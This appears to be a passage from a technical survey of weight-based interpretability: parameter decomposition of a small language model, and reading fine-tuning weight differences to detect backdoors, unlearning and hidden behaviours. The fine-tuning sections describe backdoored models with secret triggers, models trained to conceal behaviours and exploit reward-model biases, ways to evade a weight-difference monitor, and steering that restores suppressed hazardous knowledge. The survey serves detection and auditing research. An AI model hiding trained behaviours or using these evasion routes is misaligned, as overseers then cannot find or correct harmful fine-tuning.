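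VPD keeps the random test and adds an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. The adversary can't weaken a subcomponent whose importance is 1. So if removing a subcomponent harms the output, training must either mark it as important or change the subcomponents so that removing it does less harm. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they got decompositions in which an adversary could make the output worse than random.

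However, an unlimited adversary would be too strict a test. The 1,000 small effects in the example could be interference between unrelated circuits, which should count as unneeded on this input. An adversary can exploit such noise only by tuning its choices to a particular input. To make this difficult during training, the researchers carry the adversary's choices over from one batch of text to the next and update them only three times per batch. When they evaluate the finished decomposition, a new adversary has to make the same choices for every text in a batch, but it can still exploit faults that affect many inputs.

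### A penalty on frequent use

A rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. If both write in the direction $u$, but one reads $a$ and the other reads $b$, they merge into a single subcomponent:

$$ua^T+ub^T=u(a+b)^T.$$

SPD has no reason to separate them. If each mechanism is needed on 50 different tokens, the penalty counts 100 uses whether they share a subcomponent or not. VPD adds a second penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Let $s_c=\sum g_c^p$, summed over all tokens in a batch, so that $s_c$ roughly counts how often subcomponent $c$ is needed. The penalty for each subcomponent is

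$$s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

The penalty is $100\log_2 101\approx666$for the merged subcomponent and $2\times50\log_2 51\approx567$ for the two separate ones, so splitting it lowers the loss. One justification is that a frequently used subcomponent has to be stored more precisely to keep the total error small. But the researchers chose the formula mainly by trial and error, and they don't claim it is the best measure of simplicity.

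The subcomponents of a matrix may not add up to it exactly, so VPD also keeps track of the remainder, $\Delta=W-\sum_c u_cv_c^T$. It treats the remainder as never needed, which allows the adversary to add any fraction of it. For a batch of $N$ tokens, the full loss is

$$\tfrac12L_{\text{adversarial}}+\tfrac12L_{\text{random}}+\frac{\beta_1}{N}\sum_cs_c+\frac{\beta_2}{N}\sum_cs_c\log_2(1+s_c)+\beta_3\,\text{mean}(\Delta^2).$$

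The first two terms are KL divergences between the original predictions and those of the ablated model. The results are especially sensitive to $\beta_1$. The decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly if $\beta_1$ is too high, and it needs too many subcomponents at once if $\beta_1$ is too low.

### The decomposed model

The language model has four layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the embedding. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 in use, counting those with an average causal importance above one in a million. An average token position needs about 205 of them, or 2.1%.

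| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a combined rank of up to 18,432. Only about half that many subcomponents are in use, including just 15 in the second layer's query matrix. If the decomposition is right, most of that matrix has almost no effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text.

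The number of subcomponents in use also seems to depend more on the model than on the method's settings. In four runs that started with between half and four times as many subcomponents, 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. If the method were building a lookup table, it would have used the extra capacity.

Decomposition takes a lot of computation. Decomposing this model used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as were used to train it. By a rough count, training the network that predicts causal importance took more computation than training the language model, because that network is several times larger.

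### How well the parts reproduce the model

The table shows the model's loss on new text with different subcomponents kept. All rows except the first leave out the remainder.

| What is kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks, as in training | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
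| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the percentage of its training computation that the original model had used when it first reached the same loss as each result. For a loss of 2.84, this is 26.9%. Because loss falls slowly late in training, the measure magnifies small differences, and a rise of just 0.01 in loss lowers the percentage by nearly 18 points. The only other published figure the researchers know of is 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder that has 16 million features. They caution that this comparison assumes both models used their training computation about equally well.

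The roughly 205 subcomponents needed at each position therefore perform noticeably worse than the original model, about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. Random masks give a lower loss because they leave about half of everything else in place. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the lower rows by training on those masks directly. They chose not to because a decomposition can do well on such masks without capturing the model's computation, as the lookup table does.

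### Attention to the previous token

In each layer, the query matrices of all six heads form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. A subcomponent can therefore act in several heads at once. Each pair of a query subcomponent $c$ and a key subcomponent $c'$ contributes

$$(v_c\cdot x)\;\big(u_c^TR(\tau)u_{c'}\big)\;(v_{c'}\cdot y)$$

to a head's attention score. Here $x$ and $y$ are the normalized stream vectors at the attending and attended positions, $R(\tau)$ is the RoPE rotation for tokens at distance $\tau$, and $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are restricted to that head. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. It also stays the same under changes of basis inside the head, because they cancel between query and key. To find out whether a pair usually raises or lowers attention, the researchers need one statistic from data, the typical sign of each subcomponent's dot product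 with the stream.

One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent, which are needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. In several heads, this pair strongly raises attention at short distances and has a weak or negative effect further away. When they removed the query subcomponent, every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens did so much less. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

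We would expect removing the largest subcomponent to have the largest effect, so the pattern over distance is more specific evidence. Together, the two results are good evidence that previous-token attention is a single mechanism spread over several heads. Those heads may copy different information, since they seem to read from different parts of the residual stream, but the evidence for this is weak because the measured overlaps are close to those of random matrices.

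The same query subcomponent also raises attention to earlier boundaries in the text, often at longer distances, together with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Analysing each head as a unit would leave the two behaviours mixed together.

Another query subcomponent shows why it helps to distinguish causal importance from activation. It activates on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but is usually causally important only when "it" or "there" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem". A query affects attention only if it matches a key, and the two key subcomponents this one mainly interacts with activate on words like "it" and "there". The match is imprecise, because the verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

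### Closing a bracket

To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and learn new importances for one prompt. They aim to use as few subcomponents as possible while keeping the probability of the chosen token high. A lenient version only multiplies each subcomponent by its new importance. The stricter version also tests weakening or removing the unneeded subcomponents, both at random and adversarially.

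After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The lenient version finds 14 subcomponents that are enough to predict it, but the prediction fails completely against an adversary. The strict version keeps 158. In outline, the model works as follows:

1. In the second layer, attention carries information about "<" to the position of "v", using the previous-token and text-boundary mechanisms described above.
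2. In the third layer, this information helps trigger a query that looks for an opening delimiter. Removing the subcomponents that write this layer's attention output at "v" lowers the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The third layer therefore helps to identify which kind of bracket is open.
3. MLP subcomponents in the third and fourth layers then promote ">". Removing the main one in the fourth layer lowers its probability to 0.158, removing the main one in the third lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

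None of the queries seems to depend on the comma, so the model should also predict a closing bracket right after "u". Its top prediction there is indeed ">", with a probability of 0.119.

The second layer's attention matters for this prediction, but the lenient test fails to show it. Removing the subcomponents that write its output at "v" from the original model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers removed them from the set of 158 instead, the probability fell to 0.021 with an adversary but stayed close to 1 under lenient masking.

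The same problem arose with "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Lenient pruning kept six subcomponents and raised the probability to 0.895, because it removed pathways that favour other words. Some of the six carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six kept, an adversary lowered the probability to below 0.0005. Strict pruning kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443. Drori's pruned circuits in sparse models had a similar fault, since they could reach the right answers in a different way from the full model.

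The strict counts may be too high. Marking a subcomponent as needed protects it from the adversary, so pruning may keep some subcomponents that would matter only under attack. The researchers also used a penalty twice as strong for the 14 subcomponents as for the 158, which accounts for part of the difference. The subcomponents that are kept can also be hard to interpret. For example, one on the gender pathway responds to text about women but also to some scientific text.

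### Editing emoticons by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in an MLP output matrix of the third layer that respond to the first characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They edited one of them so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. If $\hat o$ is the direction for "o" in the unembedding, scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

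$$W'=W-(u+\alpha\hat o)\,v^T.$$

This edit removes the old subcomponent $uv^T$ and replaces its write direction with $-\alpha\hat o$. The subcomponent's dot product with its input is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign makes the edit raise the logit of "o". The edit needs no training, only a choice of the strength $\alpha$.

For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. They trained the adapters to predict "o" and to leave predictions on the 20 tokens on either side unchanged. Adapters trained on 10 examples changed these nearby predictions less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions elsewhere more. Adapters trained on 947 examples changed both nearby and other predictions less than the edit did.

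Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD identifies real computational machinery, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The researchers call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also measured success only on tokens where the subcomponent was active, so any emoticons it missed didn't count against the edit. Because the edit replaces the write direction, its success mainly shows that the read direction detects emoticons. The summary acknowledges that fine-tuning still performs better, but the researchers suggest that manual edits may be most useful when labelled examples are scarce or when people need to understand the change.

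### How far the decomposition can be trusted

The decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one. The KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimization, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing the right combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can therefore ruin the output. The adversary had to use the same ablations on 128 texts at once, so it probably wasn't just exploiting noise in individual texts.

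It is unclear how much of a fault incomplete robustness is, since complete robustness would rule out some sensible decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues propose, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to make. For example, if someone removes subcomponents needed only for biology, the model should behave as before on other subjects. This standard is reasonable for editing, but it gives no general threshold for a correct decomposition. The researchers also say they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model.

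Different runs also find different subcomponents. The researchers repeated the decomposition with other random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. These values are well above those for untrained subcomponents (about 0.13 for directions and 0.01 for matrices), but far below 1, which would be a perfect match. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case each run finds one of several valid ways to divide up the weights.

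VPD can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs require one without the other. It isolated previous-token attention, which is almost always active, but it would struggle to separate several mechanisms that the model uses on every token.

The accounts of brackets and pronouns are also not complete algorithms. They rely on attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt. We can't calculate the model's output from such a graph, because it doesn't describe how neurons combine their inputs. As with APD, the estimates can be far too low when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token. The researchers also made a first attempt to measure how subcomponents interact at the neurons. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact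 with almost everything. This pattern would make a fuller account easier, but the researchers call the measure crude.

All of this evidence comes from the method's developers, who have released their code and training logs so that others can check it. The model is also tiny by current standards, and Goodfire expects larger ones to require further changes to the method. A two-layer model trained on simple stories gave cleaner subcomponents and graphs, so the results may become harder to interpret as models grow and their training text becomes more varied.

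## Reading what fine-tuning changed in the weights

Many language models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. By July 2025, people could download more than 3,000 versions of Llama-2 7B alone, as Zhong and Raghunathan note in *Watch the Weights* (2025). Developers often keep their fine-tuning data private, but anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}.$$

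Given the same input $a$, the outputs of the fine-tuned and base weight matrices differ by exactly $\Delta W\,a$, which leaves out whatever the base weights already did. The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so both models normally use the same coordinates, unlike two networks trained from different random seeds.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method on fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights. It detected every attack on some models but did little better than chance on others.

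### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning often changes the weights in a way that is simpler than the weights themselves. Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns an update $BA$ that is added to it. If $W$ is $m\times n$, then $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$, so the update has rank at most $r$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$.

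Even within this limit, a single direction can account for most of the weight change. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A matrix with singular values of 10, 3 and 3 has a rank of 3 but a stable rank of 1.18. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on LessWrong, found stable ranks mostly between 1 and 2 in adapters trained to give a model a single hidden behaviour. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and has no built-in limit on rank.

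An adapter file stores $B$ and $A$ separately, but they have the same freedom as the paired matrices in an attention head. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $M$,

$$(BM)(M^{-1}A)=B(MM^{-1})A=BA.$$

A method for comparing adapters should therefore work from the product or correct for $M$.

### Monitoring the leading directions

Zhong and Raghunathan apply singular value decomposition to the weight differences of the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. They keep the 20 leading write directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and use them to monitor the model:

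1. For each token, they calculate the cosine similarity between the model's activations and every direction.
2. They record the highest and lowest values seen so far for each direction.
3. If a token falls outside this range, they flag the input and widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If ordinary inputs all come from the same distribution, the $n$th input is as likely as any other to have the highest value along a given direction, so it sets a new high with probability $1/n$, and a new low with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs, though the actual rate may be much lower.

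The table shows results for two kinds of fine-tuned model. Backdoored models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Unlearned models were trained to suppress certain knowledge or content, and the monitor should flag questions about it. The last two columns give false positives on ordinary conversations and on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test.

| Fine-tuned model | Target completions flagged | False positives, conversations | False positives, MMLU |
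|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with LoRA, four types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| Multi-trigger backdoor added with LoRA | 66.67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Backdoors added with full fine-tuning, three types | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Backdoors added through poisoned human feedback | 99.81% | 0.70% | 0.26% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and hacking | 36.21% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
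| Unlearned: harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarize the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the second row. They suspect detection was worse there because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words. If they are right, an attacker could make a backdoor harder to detect by choosing a trigger word that is common in ordinary conversations.

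The method is described as data-free, and it does find the directions without data. Monitoring, however, requires ordinary conversations to set the ranges, and it can flag a trigger only when somebody uses it. The size of the singular values also doesn't indicate which direction belongs to a backdoor. In one poisoned model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked only twelfth by singular value in its matrix.

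Changing a model's activations along these directions affects its behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan used this to restore about 77% of one unlearned model's original performance on hazardous biology questions and 39% on hacking questions. A similar change, combined with a short addition to the prompt, raised the success rate of attacks on another unlearned model from 9.6% to 82.08%. The method could therefore help attackers as well as auditors.

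The same directions can suggest what a developer emphasized in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, but for only one or two in OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

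Finding no direction for a subject doesn't mean the subject was absent from the fine-tuning data. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of OLMo's data, but none of the descriptions mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

### Keeping only the largest component

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* decomposes the weight differences of the 56 models in AuditBench, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it. The post's hypothesis is that the largest singular component of each weight difference holds the behaviour, while smaller ones hold the training against confession. If so, deleting the smaller components should make the model confess.

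The researchers reduced every weight difference to rank one and asked each resulting model 15 questions about its unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the test counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations, which was no better than ordinary prompting.

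One likely reason is that deleting the training against confession helps only if the model could already describe its behaviour. Before that training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%. The guess about the singular components is still untested, since other effects of the deletion could also make a model confess.

AuditBench also suits this method because each of its models has just one hidden behaviour. The researchers also tried the method on another model, which had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. Keeping one component revealed none of these biases, and keeping two or three components revealed three of the 52.

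Translating the leading directions into tokens seems less useful. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on adapters for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in the token list for at least one combination of layer, direction and sign. With so many lists to search, finding a command word at the top of one doesn't help tell the adapters apart.

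### Training a reader on adapters

Instead of inspecting directions, researchers can train a second network to recognize what an adapter does. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, first remove the ambiguity caused by $M$. They use QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small square matrix $R$. With $B=Q_BR_B$ and $A^T=Q_AR_A$,

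$$BA=Q_B\,(R_BR_A^T)\,Q_A^T.$$

The matrix in brackets is only $r\times r$, and its singular value decomposition is enough to compute that of the whole update. Every choice of $M$ gives the same result, apart from the signs of the singular vectors and the choice of vectors when singular values are equal. In a test, this method took 0.78 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full update directly.

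W2T then feeds each component's read direction, write direction and singular value to a transformer. On adapters for an image generator, it predicted attributes of the faces in the training photos with an average F1 score of 50.4 out of 100. Networks given the raw factors scored 6.1 to 15.6. An earlier design that handles the ambiguity within the network scored 48.6, so correcting for $M$ seems to matter more than how it is done. When Han and colleagues gave W2T the raw factors instead, most of its advantage disappeared.

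W2T also predicted the accuracy of adapters on a science test with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. It was much worse at identifying the emotions in an adapter's training text, scoring 61 where guessing scores 50. The canonical form still depends on the base model's coordinates. A reader trained on adapters for one version of the image generator worked almost as well on the next version, but there is no reason to expect this for an unrelated model.

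W2T chooses from a fixed set of labels, while *LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. To train these models without human labels, the researchers fine-tune many adapters on small sets of web documents, then train the models to answer questions about those documents from the adapter alone. The published *LoRAcles* training data covers about 27,600 adapters with 1 to 22 documents each, on subjects from asthma care to towing hitches. Training sets had up to 100,000 adapters, and performance rose steadily with the number of adapters.

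The paper reports that these readers achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, although the benchmark's hidden behaviours are quite unlike web documents. They could also describe some changes made by full fine-tuning. The paper also reports that they often hallucinate and pick up only the most noticeable changes, so they are less useful for models that fine-tuning has changed in many ways.

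The score on AuditBench depends on the scoring rules. A project page for an intermediate version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, reports a peak of 48.2%, counting a model as solved if any of six answers matched the hidden behaviour. According to the page, accepting loose paraphrases inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. An earlier version scored 0% because the sizes of its inputs varied 32-fold between adapters of different ranks, and it never learned to use them.

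A reader that ignores the weights can still write plausible answers, so the developers also test readers with the wrong adapter. For *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3*, the loss on correct answers was 1.926 with the right adapter and 2.470 with a wrong one, so the right adapter made each token of the correct answer about 1.7 times as likely on average. This reader usually identified the subject, such as stone-crushing machinery, but sometimes got specific names wrong. Another reader, *LoRAcle*, did worse with the wrong adapter than with random inputs, as we would expect if it relies on what the weights contain.

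### Making a model describe its own change

Goel and colleagues have the fine-tuned model itself answer the question. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned thousands of models to bring up a secret topic, such as basketball, whenever a message began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained one extra adapter on 4,660 of these models. With this adapter added, each model had to name its topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" The extra adapter doesn't receive $B$ and $A$ as separate inputs, so the ambiguity between them doesn't matter here.

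The adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B on 100 models it hadn't seen in training. Answers from asking the models directly scored only about 1.2 and 1.1. The adapter did almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, so it hadn't just learned to respond to codes. A second adapter, trained to summarize news stories that a model had learned, scored 4.22 and 4.56.

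However, neither adapter could handle the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on news stories, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on topics. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data. The LoRAcles' much broader training is meant to avoid this problem.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models. Their explanation, which they consider partly speculative, is that a network can recognize a code without storing it in a form that is easy to read back, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled version of it.

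It is also unclear whether the method reads weights at all. The extra adapter works while the fine-tuned model is running, so it may have learned to interpret the activations that the changed weights produce.

### Reading a whole network

Without a base model to subtract, a reader has to interpret all the weights at once. *Weight Oracles* attempts this for one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters, excluding embeddings. Its high accuracy at predicting their outputs depends on having ordinary code do everything except the multiplications by weight matrices, which a language model does in five separate passes. Training had stalled when the language model had to compute a whole MLP block in one pass, because it ignored the MLP's weights and based its predictions on the block's input.

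The researchers then trained an oracle to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" The networks it was trained on had harmless defects but no backdoors. To look for backdoors in new networks, the researchers combined the oracle's answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score. A backdoored network scored higher than a clean one 93% of the time for the main type of backdoor, and 81% of the time for a mixture of four types. Within that mixture, a simple statistic based on the attention weights did slightly better than the suspicion score on the main type, but no better than chance on two of the others.

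The oracle flagged 20% of clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of the main type of backdoor. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would contain one. The researchers say the oracle detects statistical signs that tend to accompany backdoors, such as unusually strong attention weights, rather than the backdoor mechanism itself. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks lowered the score on the mixture from 81% to 73%. Feeding in raw weights becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

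In the test by Ahmed, Claude Opus 5.5 had no special training for reading weights. It was good at local calculations. For example, it correctly worked out from statistics stored in one network that training had stopped after about three steps. But it mistook training data made up of fast-food photos for CIFAR-10, and still guessed CIFAR-10 with 45% confidence after Ahmed scrambled the weights. In the satellite-image classifier, it found a feature for dark green that favoured the output for trees, but it named that output "frog".

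Claude said it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. Following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader, so the test doesn't show what a model with a calculator could do. Ahmed also describes a result from the report by Takehi and colleagues on GPT-6 Astra. Astra couldn't tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could once it was allowed to look at their attention patterns.

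### What a correct answer establishes

A trained reader only needs to find a feature of the weights that correlates with the right answer in its training examples. W2T, for example, can predict an adapter's accuracy without representing how the adapter answers any question. When a reader correctly identifies a hidden behaviour in new models, this shows that the weights contain enough information to identify it, but not which weights produce the behaviour or how.

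Closely matching a fine-tuned model's behaviour may not reveal what fine-tuning changed. In a comment on Goel and colleagues' post about their method, a researcher describes training an artificial prompt that made a base model behave very similarly to its fine-tuned version. The prompt resembled neither the real change nor the trigger.

A reader's accuracy on one kind of fine-tuning is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The topic and news adapters, for example, failed on each other's tasks. To trust a reader on a new kind of model, we need to test it on examples of that kind with known answers, including models where nothing is hidden. Otherwise, we can't tell how often it reports a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

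Even a reader trained to find secrets in a network's weights may be unable to find some of them. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* describes small networks that memorized secret strings through ordinary training. For 64-bit strings in three-layer networks, a trained reader's 16 best guesses included an average of 1.82 of the 16 secrets, and its best 1,024 included 3.28. Methods that search for inputs found almost none. LoRAcles reports the first real success at describing triggers from an adapter's weights, but those triggers are defined by their meaning, which probably leaves more recognizable traces than random digits do.

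If a reader claims that a model overuses emoji, anyone can check by prompting it. A behaviour that depends on a secret trigger is much harder to confirm, because without the trigger the model behaves normally whether or not the reader is right.

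## The methods compared on one small network and against activation-based methods

Researchers have mostly tested the methods for reading weights on different networks, so it is hard to tell which differences in the results come from the methods. We can avoid this by applying several methods to one network small enough to work out by hand.

### Three features in two dimensions

The network is a smaller version of the toy model that stores five features as a pentagon. It compresses three nonnegative inputs into two dimensions and maps them back to three outputs:

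$$y=\text{ReLU}(W^TWx),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}2&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Column $w_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The three columns have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. Multiplying the matrices along the path gives

$$W^TW=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

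Each feature raises its own output and lowers the other two. This table exactly describes the computation before the ReLU, and it stays the same under any invertible change of basis in the two hidden dimensions. When only one feature is present, the ReLU sets the negative values to zero and the network copies its input perfectly. Replacing every $-\frac12$ with zero would not change the output for these inputs.

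With the input $(1,1,0)$, the output is $(\frac12,\frac12,0)$. Replacing the $-\frac12$ entries with zero would change it to $(1,1,0)$, so these entries now affect the output. If the network's task is to copy its input, they are interference weights, and removing them improves the output. If the task is to make features weaken each other when they occur together, they are functional. The weights are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether the entries are interference or functional.

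Singular value decomposition is less informative here because both singular values of $W$ are $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$, so the read directions are not unique. One valid pair, proportional to $(2,-1,-1)$ and $(0,1,-1)$, seems to contrast feature 1 with the other two and feature 2 with feature 3. An equally valid pair, proportional to $(-1,2,-1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$, singles out feature 2 instead. A symmetry can make one of these arbitrary pairs look like the only answer. If we double the first row of $W$ and halve the first column of $W^T$, the function stays the same, but the singular values of the first matrix become about 2.45 and 1.22, and the decomposition returns only the first pair.

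Parameter decomposition can split $W$ into three rank-one parts, one for each column, and $W^T$ into three, one for each row. On the input $(1,0,0)$, the parts of $W$ for features 2 and 3 output zero. The corresponding parts of $W^T$ output values between $-\frac12$ and 0, depending on how much we shrink them, and the ReLU sets these to zero. We can therefore remove the unneeded parts in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the network's output. Singular components don't allow this. If we keep only the component of $W$ whose input direction is $(2,-1,-1)$, the input $(0,1,0)$ produces $(0,\frac14,\frac14)$ instead of $(0,1,0)$.

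On $(1,1,0)$, the decomposition needs two parts from each matrix. It doesn't separate copying from the $-\frac12$ connections, because both come from the same parts. For example, the connection from feature 2 to output 1 is $w_1\cdot w_2$, and removing either part involved would also stop the network from copying a feature. The decomposition therefore shows which parts the network uses on an input, but not whether every interaction between them is useful.

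The choice of data can also change the decomposition. Suppose every training input contains exactly two features, each with a value of 1. The input $(1,1,0)$ is stored as $w_1+w_2=-w_3$, and the other two pairs are stored as $-w_2$ and $-w_1$. A sparse autoencoder trained on these hidden vectors could use one dictionary entry for each pair, just as it may learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". But parameter decomposition could do something similar, because

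$$W=-\tfrac12w_3(1,1,-1)-\tfrac12w_2(1,-1,1)-\tfrac12w_1(-1,1,1).$$

These three parts also add up exactly to $W$. Each responds to one pair and gives zero on the other two, so an input needs only one part of $W$ instead of two. A method that minimizes the number of parts per input should select this split. Requiring the parts to add up to the weights rules out many descriptions, but which of the remaining ones the method finds still depends on the data.

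### Reconstruction against sparsity

Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed VPD, the adversarial version of parameter decomposition, made the most detailed comparison on real language models. They compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder on their four-layer model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to the outputs of several MLPs. The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts.

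Counting active parts fairly is difficult because the parts differ in size. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix in this model has $768+3{,}072=3{,}840$ parameters, while a per-layer transcoder feature has two vectors of length 768, or 1,536 parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways:

- the average number of active subcomponents per matrix, or of active features per transcoder
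- the number that contribute to each MLP's output, since VPD splits two matrices per MLP and a cross-layer feature can affect several MLPs
- the total number of parameters in the active parts.

At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did under all three counts. But the test favoured VPD, which is trained to preserve the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each MLP's output. Transcoder training therefore penalises an error in full even if it barely affects the final prediction.

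To remove this difference, the researchers trained new transcoders in three settings to preserve the final output. In the first, each transcoder receives the errors made by earlier ones. In the second, each receives the original model's residual stream. In the third, only one MLP is replaced at a time. The table shows how much per-layer transcoders raise the loss above the original model's 2.71.

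| Method | Tested in its training setting | Tested in another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when transcoders are trained for the final output and tested in the same setting they were trained in. With 16 active features per layer, for example, transcoders trained on the original stream raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But they did much worse in other settings. Those trained with the errors of earlier transcoders present seem to have learned to correct for one another's mistakes instead of imitating the MLPs.

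VPD's consistency is useful for studying layers separately and then combining the results. It may come partly from VPD's training, which replaces random subsets of the weight matrices and so covers conditions similar to those in all three tests. Bushnaq and colleagues did not train a transcoder with similar random replacements, so the comparison can't show how much of the consistency comes from decomposing weights.

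### Coherence and splitting

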